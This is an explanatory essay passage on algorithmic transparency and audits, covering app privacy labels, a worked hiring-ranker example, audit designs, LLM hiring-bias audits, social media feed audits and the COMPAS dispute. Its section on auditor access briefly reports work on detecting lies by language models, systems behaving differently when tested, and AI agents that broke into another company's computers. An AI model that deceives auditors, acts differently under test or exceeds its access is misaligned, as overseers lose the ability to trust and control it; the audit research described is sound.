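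Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iPhone apps, recorded what data they sent over the internet, worked out the likely purpose, and compared the results with the apps' privacy labels. Two thirds of the labels were wrong. Most of these omitted some data, and others gave the wrong purposes or only some of the right ones. However, the researchers had narrowed their sample using two signs of trouble (handling sensitive data and having a label that disagreed with the privacy policy), so the result is not an estimate for the whole App Store. A smaller test, which *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) summarizes, found undeclared data in 16% of apps. That figure may be too low, because such a test can detect only what an app sends while somebody is running it.

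For Google's store, *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) also tested apps by running them. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) instead compared each label with the same developer's privacy policy.

| Store | What researchers compared | Apps | Labels with a mismatch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Label and data sent | 1,687 | 16% | *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* |
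| Apple | Label and data sent, selected apps | 5,102 | 67% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Google | Label and app's behaviour | nearly 5,000 | 81% | Arkalakis and colleagues |
| Google | Label and privacy policy, games | 7,770 | 53% | Silva and colleagues |
| Google | Label and privacy policy, other apps | 1,711 | 61% | Silva and colleagues |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than the others. When a label and a policy disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Silva and colleagues also used language models to read the policies, so some of the mismatches may be their software's mistakes. In a benchmark test, it found only about 70% of the passages on collecting and sharing data, although about 95% of its picks were correct.

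They also searched the games' code for possible requests for sensitive data such as location or financial details. The privacy policies covered 66.8% of these and the labels only 36.4%. A request in the code may never run, so neither figure measures honesty exactly. The stores introduced labels because hardly anyone reads the policies, so it is still discouraging that the labels were less complete.

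The main cause is probably developers' mistakes rather than deceit. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2023) found over-reporting as well as under-reporting in the labels of 1.1 million Android apps, and a developer has no obvious motive for declaring data that the app does not collect. Developers misunderstand the categories, forget about data they collected earlier, and often do not know what other companies' code does inside their app. Of 18 suppliers of such code that Xiao and colleagues examined, 14 gave developers wrong, incomplete or vague advice on filling in Apple's label. One supplier, Flurry, was collecting precise locations through 76 of the apps, but its advice did not mention location.

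This weakens the argument that the vendor can best explain the system because the vendor made it. A developer who adds Flurry's code to a game is the game's vendor, but an outsider who records the game's internet traffic may learn more about the game than the developer knows. A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's language model is in a similar position. In the app stores, outsiders who ran the apps after release discovered how unreliable the labels were.

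A label for a ranking would avoid some of these errors. App developers answer a questionnaire, whereas Ranking Facts calculates its panels from a table, so nobody can misunderstand a category or forget an attribute that the table contains. The table may still be wrong or selective. Suppose the vendor of the hiring ranker counts only applicants with an experience mark of at least .40 as qualified, and makes the label from those. G and H, both from group Y, drop out. The shortlist is the same, with one Y among four, but Y now makes up a third of the applicants instead of half. On the pairwise measure, a member of Y ranks above a member of X in 3 of 8 pairs instead of 3 of 16. Every calculation on the new label is correct, and a reader could not tell that two people were missing.

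### What readers do with a label

Readers can find facts on a label more easily than in a long document. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) cites a 2010 online study in which standardized privacy labels helped people assess companies' practices faster and more accurately, especially when they were short of time. Holland and colleagues add that people enjoyed reading the labels more than the alternatives.

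People who understand a system better are not always better at noticing when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some could see how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the price. All the models made the same predictions.

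People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict for another apartment, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when the advice was good. On unusual apartments, where the model was badly wrong, people who could see its workings corrected it less than people who could not. The researchers suspect that those who saw the workings had too much information to take in.

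These participants saw something very like a Recipe panel, so the result counts mainly against syntactic transparency. A recruiter who has the hiring ranker's formula might check the arithmetic for G, find that it comes to .690, and never ask whether the software that read G's CV missed a job and so gave too low a mark for experience. An Ingredients panel might prompt the recruiter to look at the experience marks more carefully, but it might also add to what the recruiter has to read.

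Liang and colleagues tested whether documentation affects which models people choose. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. Developers evidently notice a card, but downloads don't measure whether it leads them to a more suitable model.

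Food labels have a much longer record. A 1990 law made a standard nutrition panel compulsory in the United States. In surveys that Holland and colleagues cite, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when deciding what to buy or eat, and five years after the law about a third had stopped buying some food because of the panel. What people eat has changed less. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies and found that labels reduced calorie intake by 6.6%. *Demystifying CO2* (Filipowicz, Shamma and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a small but consistent effect. It adds that calorie counts on restaurant menus made customers better informed but didn't get them to eat less, and that people who already know a lot about nutrition use nutrition panels most effectively.

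Labelling had some larger effects on what manufacturers sold. In the same meta-analysis, it reduced the sodium in products by 8.9% and the artificial trans fat by 64.3%. The sodium figure comes from only four studies and the trans fat figure from three, and manufacturers had other reasons to give up trans fat. Labels had no clear effect on the calories or saturated fat in products. Still, the results suggest that a label can do some good even if few people read it, because the manufacturer has to read it and may then decide to improve the product.

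The same could happen with rankers. If the vendor of the hiring ranker had to print that one of the four people on the shortlist came from group Y, it might reconsider the weight for experience, since reducing it slightly would put two people from each group on the shortlist. That change might not make the ranker better at finding good employees. Food manufacturers improved the ingredients that the panel listed and that the public was worried about. A vendor would likewise have a reason to improve what the label measures, but no particular reason to improve anything else.

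### The case against publishing

In their 2017 law review article, Kroll, Huey and colleagues raised objections that would apply even if vendors filled in every label correctly and readers understood it. They accepted that full or partial transparency often helps, but they doubted that it is always possible or desirable, and thought that it could not make a system accountable by itself.

Kroll and colleagues' best-known objection to disclosure is that it lets people game the system. They quote the popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a tax authority publishes the signs of evasion it looks for in a return, evaders will avoid showing them. Many scoring systems are exposed to this problem because they use indirect signs to estimate something nobody can measure directly, such as the risk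 that a borrower will default. Someone who knows the signs can change them without changing the risk.

In the hiring ranker, a supervised test would be hard to fake, but anyone can pad a CV. Suppose all eight applicants learn how much experience matters and raise their experience marks to .95, the current highest. G, E and C would take the top three places, and A, B and H would tie for fourth. H, who has the least experience of the eight, would be level with A, who has the most. The employer would no longer learn anything from the experience marks.

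Kroll and colleagues argue for this effect without measuring it, but college rankings offer some evidence. U.S. News publishes the weights in its ranking of American universities, and small classes used to raise a university's score. Columbia University reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, used the university's class directory to put the true figure between 62.7% and 66.9%. Columbia later admitted that it had reported incorrect data. The case shows that publishing a formula doesn't prevent an organisation from supplying flattering figures, though it doesn't prove that publishing the weights was to blame, since any university could guess that small classes would help.

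Keeping part of the rule secret prevents gaming less well than it may seem to. Stoyanovich and Goodman conceded in 2016 that a label need not reveal the full rule, so the vendor could publish the Ingredients panel and withhold the Recipe. But the applicants who inflated their experience in the example above only needed to know which attribute decides the result, not that its weight was 0.3, and the Ingredients panel shows that attribute more plainly than the formula does.

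Kroll and colleagues give a better answer in a footnote, where they say that people are more likely to game an attribute that is easy to change and only loosely connected with what the system is meant to estimate. A lender who publishes that it considers annual income runs less risk, because income is hard to alter and closely related to the ability to repay. On this view, a vendor can be more open about using experience if it takes it from confirmed employment records rather than from CVs. Some responses to a published rule are also welcome. An applicant who reads the label and then gets more experience is doing what the employer would want.

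A partial label better protects trade secrets, such as the formula a lender uses to assess borrowers. The vendor of the hiring ranker could report that the order by experience has a correlation of .95 with the order by score, and a recruiter would learn more from this than from the three weights. Similarly, Holland and colleagues designed some modules in their dataset label to stand in for data the owner cannot release.

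Private data are harder to protect, because even summary figures can reveal them. In the detailed view of the hiring label, the minimum, median and maximum experience marks of the four successful applicants would be .70, .825 and .95. One of the four, D, has a mark of .75. The median of four marks is halfway between the middle two, so D can work out that the other middle mark is .90. D then knows the other three applicants' experience marks, though not which mark is whose. Holland and colleagues recognized a similar danger in their own statistical modules. Such a calculation would reveal much less with hundreds of applicants. A vendor could also round the figures or leave out the minimum and maximum, but the label would then be less informative about the small shortlists that employers tend to make.

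Kroll and colleagues also point out that disclosures go out of date. Engineers keep changing search engines and spam filters, partly because people keep trying to outwit them. Some systems learn from every decision they make, so any description of their rule is obsolete as soon as it appears. The usual reply is to update the label. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, makes this one of its four principles for documentation. Software can recompute most of a ranking label whenever the rule or the data change. However, an employer deciding whether to buy a ranker can see labels only for past vacancies, and these may not describe the current ranker if it has changed since then.

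The last objection is that people can still wonder whether the vendor really applied the disclosed rule to them. With a simple ranker, they can partly check. If the vendor gives D the three marks and publishes the weights, D can calculate the score of .750 and confirm that it is right. Kroll and colleagues observe that most people could not do this for a complicated system, and they also identify a problem that remains even when people can do the calculation.

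Suppose somebody at the vendor had quietly raised F's score from .695 to .760 as a favour. F would now be fourth, and D would be fifth and lose the interview. D would find nothing wrong when checking their own score of .750. Only F could discover the change by checking their own score, and F has no reason to complain. A label that the vendor computed from the altered scores would look normal too, with three X and one Y on the shortlist as before. The label describes the results that the vendor reports and cannot show how the vendor arrived at them. Chmielinski and colleagues want documentation to be compulsory, but they too call it "necessary but not sufficient for accountability".

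## How audits test a system's behaviour

Anyone who had all eight applicants' marks and could rerun the hiring ranker would soon discover that F got an interview through a favour, because F's score would come out lower than before. Audits produce this kind of evidence without relying on the vendor's account of its results. What an auditor can find depends on how much of the system and its data they can access and how many cases they can test.

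Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Sandvig and colleagues explain that such studies, including those that send employers matched applications under different names, estimate how common discrimination is across many landlords or employers, none of whom matters much individually. An audit of an algorithm usually targets a single company, so it is more likely to meet organized opposition.

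### Five audit designs

The designs that Sandvig and colleagues proposed for online platforms differ mainly in what the auditor has to obtain. A code audit requires the program itself. Reading it shows what rule the engineers wrote and, if the system learns from data, what they trained it to optimise. The system's effects are much harder to determine from the code. Reddit, a discussion site, published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers then disagreed in public about what one part of it did. To find out, people ran the code on data and looked at the output. For the hiring ranker, a code audit would confirm that the formula does not use group membership. It would miss the importance of experience and the favour to F, which somebody did by hand.

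In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms and found that few researchers had tried code audits. Bandy recommended more of them, since companies were publishing more of their code.

In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what the system showed them or ask them to share their records, so they need nothing from the platform. The answers may reveal a problem worth investigating, but people misremember, and surveys on questions with a socially expected answer have had error rates as high as 50%. The volunteers may also include too few people from the group that fares badly. Even if that group reports worse results, researchers cannot tell from the survey whether the algorithm treats its members differently or they use the system differently.

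In a scraping audit, a program sends a platform many requests and records the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to find that Netflix sorted its films into 76,897 narrow genres, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". Scraping describes what a site publishes well, but it does not show what the site would serve to different kinds of people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) adds that a small change to a site's layout can break the scraper. Auditors can avoid this by using an API, the interface a platform provides for outside programs, but then the platform decides which data they get.

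Sock puppets are programs that pretend to be users. Audits that use them are the closest to the classic audit study, because researchers can create accounts that differ in only one respect and attribute any difference in treatment to it. Researchers can also study traits that real people would be reluctant to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. But a puppet only roughly imitates a person, and a large number of puppets might disturb the system under study.

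A crowdsourced audit replaces the puppets with human testers, either paid or volunteer. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising of the five designs, partly because it carries less legal risk than using bots, but it can be expensive. Auditors usually use a browser extension to record what testers see. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, researchers had shown by 2021 that this worked only on desktop computers, so such audits could miss what people see on their phones.

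### Selection rates and sample sizes

Suppose an auditor sends the hiring ranker pairs of invented applicants with identical marks, one from group X and one from group Y. Both members of each pair will get the same score because the formula ignores group. The auditor would find nothing wrong, even though only one of the four interviews went to group Y. To see that imbalance, the auditor has to compare what happened to the actual applicants.

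The standard measure for this is the impact ratio, which New York City also requires in audits of hiring tools. It is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths is generally evidence of adverse impact, which means that a selection procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. This is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not by itself prove an employer broke the law. In the hiring ranker's top four, the selection rate is 3/4 for X and 1/4 for Y, so the ratio is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33, far below four fifths.

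Chance could easily produce a ratio this low with so few people. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a shortlist at least this uneven if four of the eight applicants were chosen at random. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight. In 36 of them each group gets two places, and the other 34 are at least as uneven as the real shortlist, so p = 34/70 = 0.49. Only a shortlist drawn entirely from one group would be significant at the usual 5% level. The ratio is also very sensitive to single decisions. It would have been 1 if E had taken the last place instead of D.

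A realistic audit therefore needs many more applicants. To tell two selection rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 50% and 40%, which give an impact ratio of exactly four fifths, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 applicants per group.

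An employer with four applicants from each group per vacancy would have to combine 97 vacancies to reach that number. By then the ranker might have changed, and the outcome might depend on experience for some vacancies and on the test for others. Employers who interview a smaller share of applicants need even more data. If they interview 10% of one group and 8% of the other, the impact ratio is again four fifths, but the audit needs about 3,200 people in each group.

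Even a large sample cannot show whether a difference between groups is justified. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, point out that a group's low approval rate may reflect real differences in creditworthiness. In the hiring example, the applicants from Y have less experience than those from X. The impact ratio measures the effect of giving experience a weight of 0.3, but to decide whether that weight is fair, an employer would need to know how well experience predicts good work.

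### Audits of hiring and lending

Auditors who invent applicants can test a system with as many as their budget allows. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this method to audit 14 large language models. The researchers invented four pairs of candidates for each of 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The members of a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to arranging a phone interview. After they dropped a few incomplete cases, each model had judged 24,024 pairs.

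Bias can show only in the pairs where the two candidates got different answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a net advantage for white candidates of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. This is slightly more than the 1.6 points found among human recruiters in an earlier experiment, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

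None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Two others slightly favoured Black names, but with 14 models tested, differences that small could have arisen by chance. The remaining four showed no clear preference. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models in that test favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

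Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. They have strong evidence that newer models differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that is the only older model they tested. They suggest that developers' later training methods caused the change. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

The audit also covers models rather than hiring products, which add their own instructions, their own way of reading CVs and often a numerical score. These details can matter a good deal. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested how language models set mortgage rates for applicants labelled Black or white. When the instructions gave little more than a credit score and the applicant's race, the rates in one test differed by race in 51% of cases. The gaps were generally smaller when the models also received fuller financial information. In June 2026 a federal judge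 ruled that Workday, which sells widely used screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The results of Gao and colleagues are a reason to test software like Workday's, but they cannot replace that test.

Coots and colleagues had much better access to a real system. An online lender in the United States gave them records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including repayments and all the information its algorithm had used to estimate risk. As with the hiring ranker, sending the algorithm matched pairs would have revealed nothing, because it did not use race or sex. The researchers compared profits instead. If a lender estimates risk correctly and sets interest rates to match, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. A group whose loans are unusually profitable is probably paying too much for the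 risk it poses.

Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Women therefore seem to have paid too much relative to their actual risk, and Black borrowers too little. An audit that compared only approval rates or interest rates could have missed this or even suggested the opposite.

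The researchers then checked other explanations. A willingness to accept lower returns from safer customers could not explain the gaps, because men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups and the lender was aiming for higher returns from them. The gaps also did not seem to come from some groups being better at shopping around. The most likely cause was the lender's risk model. The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same information. They found that it underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors, but US lending law forbids lenders to use them.

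Even this audit has gaps. The lender is not allowed to ask about race, so it had to estimate each borrower's race from their name. Comparing profits also leaves out everyone the lender turned down, so it cannot detect discrimination in who gets a loan.

### Audits of social media feeds

TikTok chooses nearly everything in its main feed by algorithm, so people have little control over what they see. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited the feed with sock-puppet accounts. Each week for about six months, they set up 21 phones with new accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos favourable to one party over a day, while a few in Georgia skipped this step for comparison. All the accounts then watched whatever TikTok recommended for six days. Three language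 models classified the politics of the recommended videos from their transcripts, and the researchers checked the method against human judgements.

The accounts watched more than 280,000 videos recommended by TikTok. Those trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than those trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favourable to the other side than the Republican accounts did, most of it attacking Democrats. The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it relied only on popularity measures such as likes and comments, and none predicted a gap this large.

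The team's paper, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, reports that only 323 of 567 attempted runs were usable, because phones lost their connection or TikTok identified the accounts as bots. After 11 November 2024, TikTok's stronger bot detection stopped the study. Transcripts were available for only 23% of the unique videos, so the results do not cover political messages in the rest.

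Sock-puppet audits also depend on the algorithm responding to the political leaning assigned to each account. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan videos did not receive noticeably more political recommendations matching their assigned leaning, so the researchers had to make them run searches as well. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts only watched videos, but both the Republican and the Democratic ones received more content from their own side than untrained accounts did, so the training had some effect. It may have been less effective for one party than the other, because the Republican training videos came more often from independent creators and the Democratic ones from officeholders. If officeholders' videos had less influence on TikTok's recommendations, this could account for part of the gap.

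An audit with real people can also measure how a feed affects its users. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, randomly assigned, for seven weeks in 2023. X did not take part. Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

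Among people who had used the chronological feed, those the researchers switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Switching people off the algorithm had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. Auditors who only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it did not affect people's politics. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram used this method and found no effect. X had published its source code a few months before the experiment, but auditing the code could not have shown how people would respond.

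### What testing cannot settle

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a limit on every kind of checking. It applies to properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

No checker can tell, for every possible ranker, whether it ever gives two applicants with the same marks different scores because of their group. If such a checker existed, it could also be used to tell whether any other program, P, ever finishes. One could write a ranker that first runs P and then, if P finishes, applies the usual formula but takes 0.1 off the score of everyone in group Y. This ranker discriminates exactly when P finishes, because if P runs forever, it never scores anyone. The checker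 would therefore reveal whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

An auditor can still check a particular program despite the theorem. If each of the hiring ranker's three marks runs from 0 to 1 with two decimal places, it can take 101 values, which makes about 1.03 million combinations. The ranker scores each applicant separately, so the auditor could try every combination for both groups and know for certain whether the current version ever scores them differently for the same marks.

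Most systems accept too many different inputs for an auditor to try them all. An auditor of a language model that reads CVs, for example, has to test a sample. If n randomly chosen cases produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the model might still handle about one applicant in 1,000 incorrectly, and this result applies only to applicants like those in the sample.

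Outside tests are also better at finding differences than at explaining them. Gao and colleagues could show that a name changed a model's answer, because nothing else in the pair was different, but they could not show why. Ibrahim and colleagues say that the skew they found on TikTok might come from the platform's rules, the supply of videos or something else. A regulator who does not know the cause cannot say what TikTok should change.

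An audit's findings can go out of date quickly. Gao and colleagues found that, unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024 favoured Black names by 0.61 points, while one from 2026 had no clear preference. An employer whose vendor switched from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the 2024 model, but who still relied on an audit of the older model, would have been wrong about even the direction of the bias.

An audit can miss unequal treatment of groups it does not test. Gao and colleagues gave the two candidates in each pair the same age, so their audit could not show how older workers, one of the groups in the Workday case, were treated. An audit can also miss unequal treatment of combinations of groups. Suppose there are eight other applicants, two for each combination of X or Y with young or old, and the shortlist consists of the two young people from X and the two old people from Y. The impact ratio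 is 1 between X and Y, and also 1 between young and old, although nobody old from X or young from Y was shortlisted. Bandy's review found that such combinations needed more attention from auditors. Testing them takes a lot of data because each combination needs several hundred applicants.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole system, including its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers material around the system, such as training data, documentation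 and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests depend too much on the auditor's choice of inputs and are poor at finding rare failures. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. White-box access lets an auditor search for failures systematically, using the model's internal calculations to find which changes to an input are most likely to cause one. Outside-the-box access helps trace a problem back to the data or to a decision by the developer. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

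*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. Such access provides evidence about the actual system and works for any kind of model. The paper also says that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but a system may behave differently when somebody is testing it.

White-box access to the hiring ranker would show an auditor one line of arithmetic. The auditor would learn more from records outside the ranker, such as who applied for past vacancies and how interviewers decided their marks. If an interviewer consistently marked members of Y too low, the ranker would pass every test of its formula and still produce biased shortlists.

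In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied all three resources. When the auditors estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions in 1,650 simple models, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than seeing inside the models. Inside access was decisive when they had to detect whether a developer had falsified the evidence. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to a single internal layer provided most of the benefit.

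These results support Casper and colleagues on deception but suggest that black-box access may be enough for many audits of fairness if the auditor can make enough queries. But the models in the fairness task had only five inputs each, and the researchers had generated the data themselves. Queries also cannot replace every kind of record. Sending invented applicants to the lender's algorithm would not have shown Coots and colleagues whether the real ones repaid their loans.

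Auditors seldom choose how much access they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to the most advanced AI systems depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box queries. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

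Outsiders often have even less access to hiring rankers. Anyone can open a TikTok account and look at the feed, but a job applicant usually sees one decision and no score. A researcher who wants to run thousands of test applications through an employer's ranker generally needs permission from the employer or the vendor.

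## How reverse engineering infers a hidden rule

An audit can measure how few people from group Y the hiring ranker selects, whereas reverse engineering is used to infer the rule behind that result. Someone who discovers that experience has a weight of 0.3 can explain the result and predict what will happen to the next applicant. But the rule is harder to establish than the result, because many different rules can produce the same results.

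### Recovering the hiring ranker's weights

Suppose that applicants A, B and C compare their marks and scores, and guess correctly that the score is a weighted sum of the three marks. If t, e and i are the weights of the test, experience and the interview, they can write three equations:

A: .82t + .95e + .70i = .835

B: .80t + .90e + .75i = .820

C: .84t + .70e + .80i = .790

The only solution is t = 0.50, e = 0.30 and i = 0.20, which is the vendor's formula.

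If the vendor rounds scores to two decimals, A's score becomes .84 and the other two stay the same. The equations then give weights of about 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13. A change of 0.005 in one score shifts the test and interview weights by 0.07 each, because each of the three applicants has similar marks on both, so moving weight from one to the other barely changes their scores. Experience varies more, so its weight hardly moves. With more applicants the problem nearly disappears. The weights that best fit all eight rounded scores are within 0.002 of the true ones.

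If the vendor publishes only the ranking, each pair of neighbours gives an inequality instead of an equation. D's place above E means only that e is greater than i + 0.08t. Many sets of weights satisfy all the inequalities. Weights of 0 for the test, 0.65 for experience and 0.35 for the interview produce the published order, and so do weights of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The table lists the weights that fit each kind of information. The last row assumes that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

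| Information | Test | Experience | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores of A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rounded scores of A, B and C | 0.37 to 0.78 | 0.25 to 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.29 |
| Rounded scores of all eight (best fit) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Order of all eight | 0 to 0.83 | 0.17 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.50 |

Someone who can submit invented applicants can recover the weights even if the system reveals only ranks. An applicant with full marks for experience and zero for everything else has a hidden score of 0.30. A second applicant with only a test mark overtakes the first once that mark passes 0.60, so experience must have 0.60 times the weight of the test. The tester can find this point in about seven comparisons by halving the range each time. The same procedure shows that the interview has 0.40 times the weight of the test. If the weights add up to 1, the test's weight is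 1 / (1 + 0.60 + 0.40) = 0.50.

This assumes that the rule is a weighted sum of three marks. If it isn't, the equations for A, B and C will still give three weights, with no sign that anything is wrong. The other five applicants provide a check, since the recovered weights should predict their scores too. After the favour to F, for instance, the applicants would know that something didn't fit, but not whether somebody had changed F's score or the formula included a factor they had missed.

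### Black box tinkering

Websites that screen uploads for copyright infringement don't publish scores, and their rules may not reduce to a short formula. Perel and Elkin-Koren investigated such sites in Israel in 2013 using what they call "black box tinkering". They uploaded clips made for the purpose, each with a matched control. One clip, for example, combined harmless footage with copyrighted music, and its control had only the footage. If a site blocked the clip but kept the control, the music was presumably the reason. According to a 2017 post on the law blog IPKat about a talk by Perel, the clips also included a video that qualified as fair use.

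The researchers followed each clip from upload to removal. The research database Copyright Evidence, in its entry *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*, gives these results:

| | Video sites | Image sites |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered content at upload | 25% | 10% |
| Removed infringing content after a complaint | 50% | 12.5% |
| Told the uploader about a removal | 100% | 11% |

Some sites also removed harmless content when somebody complained about it. The percentages probably represent very few sites, since 12.5% is one in eight. They also show only roughly what a rule is. A pair of clips can show that copyrighted music triggers removal, but not how many seconds of it a site allows. To find the limit, a tester would have to upload clips with shorter and shorter extracts, much as the tester of the hiring ranker adjusts an invented applicant's mark.

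Like Kroll and colleagues, Perel and Elkin-Koren objected to relying on disclosure because code is hard to understand and keeps changing. They added that long disclosures give people more information than they can use, and that the companies running the software have few duties to publish anything. Programmers also have to turn legal standards such as "substantial similarity" into numerical thresholds, so a site could publish an honest policy of removing infringing content without revealing what it would remove. This last point is a good argument against relying on policies written in words, but a weaker one against a label that reports results, such as the share of removals that the site later reversed.

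### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, became the best-known target of reverse engineering. Its vendor, Northpointe (later renamed Equivant), kept the full formula secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation used Florida's strong public-records laws to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County. Its reporters kept the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for new offences within two years. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

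ProPublica first compared COMPAS's errors for black and white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica then fitted a statistical model to measure how race was related to the score, controlling for factors including age, sex and previous offences. It estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 77% more likely to get one for violent reoffending.

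ProPublica's comparison of errors was an audit, and it didn't depend on any theory of how COMPAS worked. Its statistical model was closer to reverse engineering. The model suggested that something associated with race raised a person's score even after allowing for age and criminal record, but that conclusion was only as reliable as ProPublica's guess about how the score used age.

Northpointe rejected the findings and relied on a different definition of fairness. By one common definition, a score is fair if it means the same thing for each group, and ProPublica's own figures come fairly close to this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy this definition and also have equal error rates across groups. *False Positives, False Negatives,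 and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal published by the federal courts, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later reported an important problem in the datasets that ProPublica had built to study reoffending within two years.

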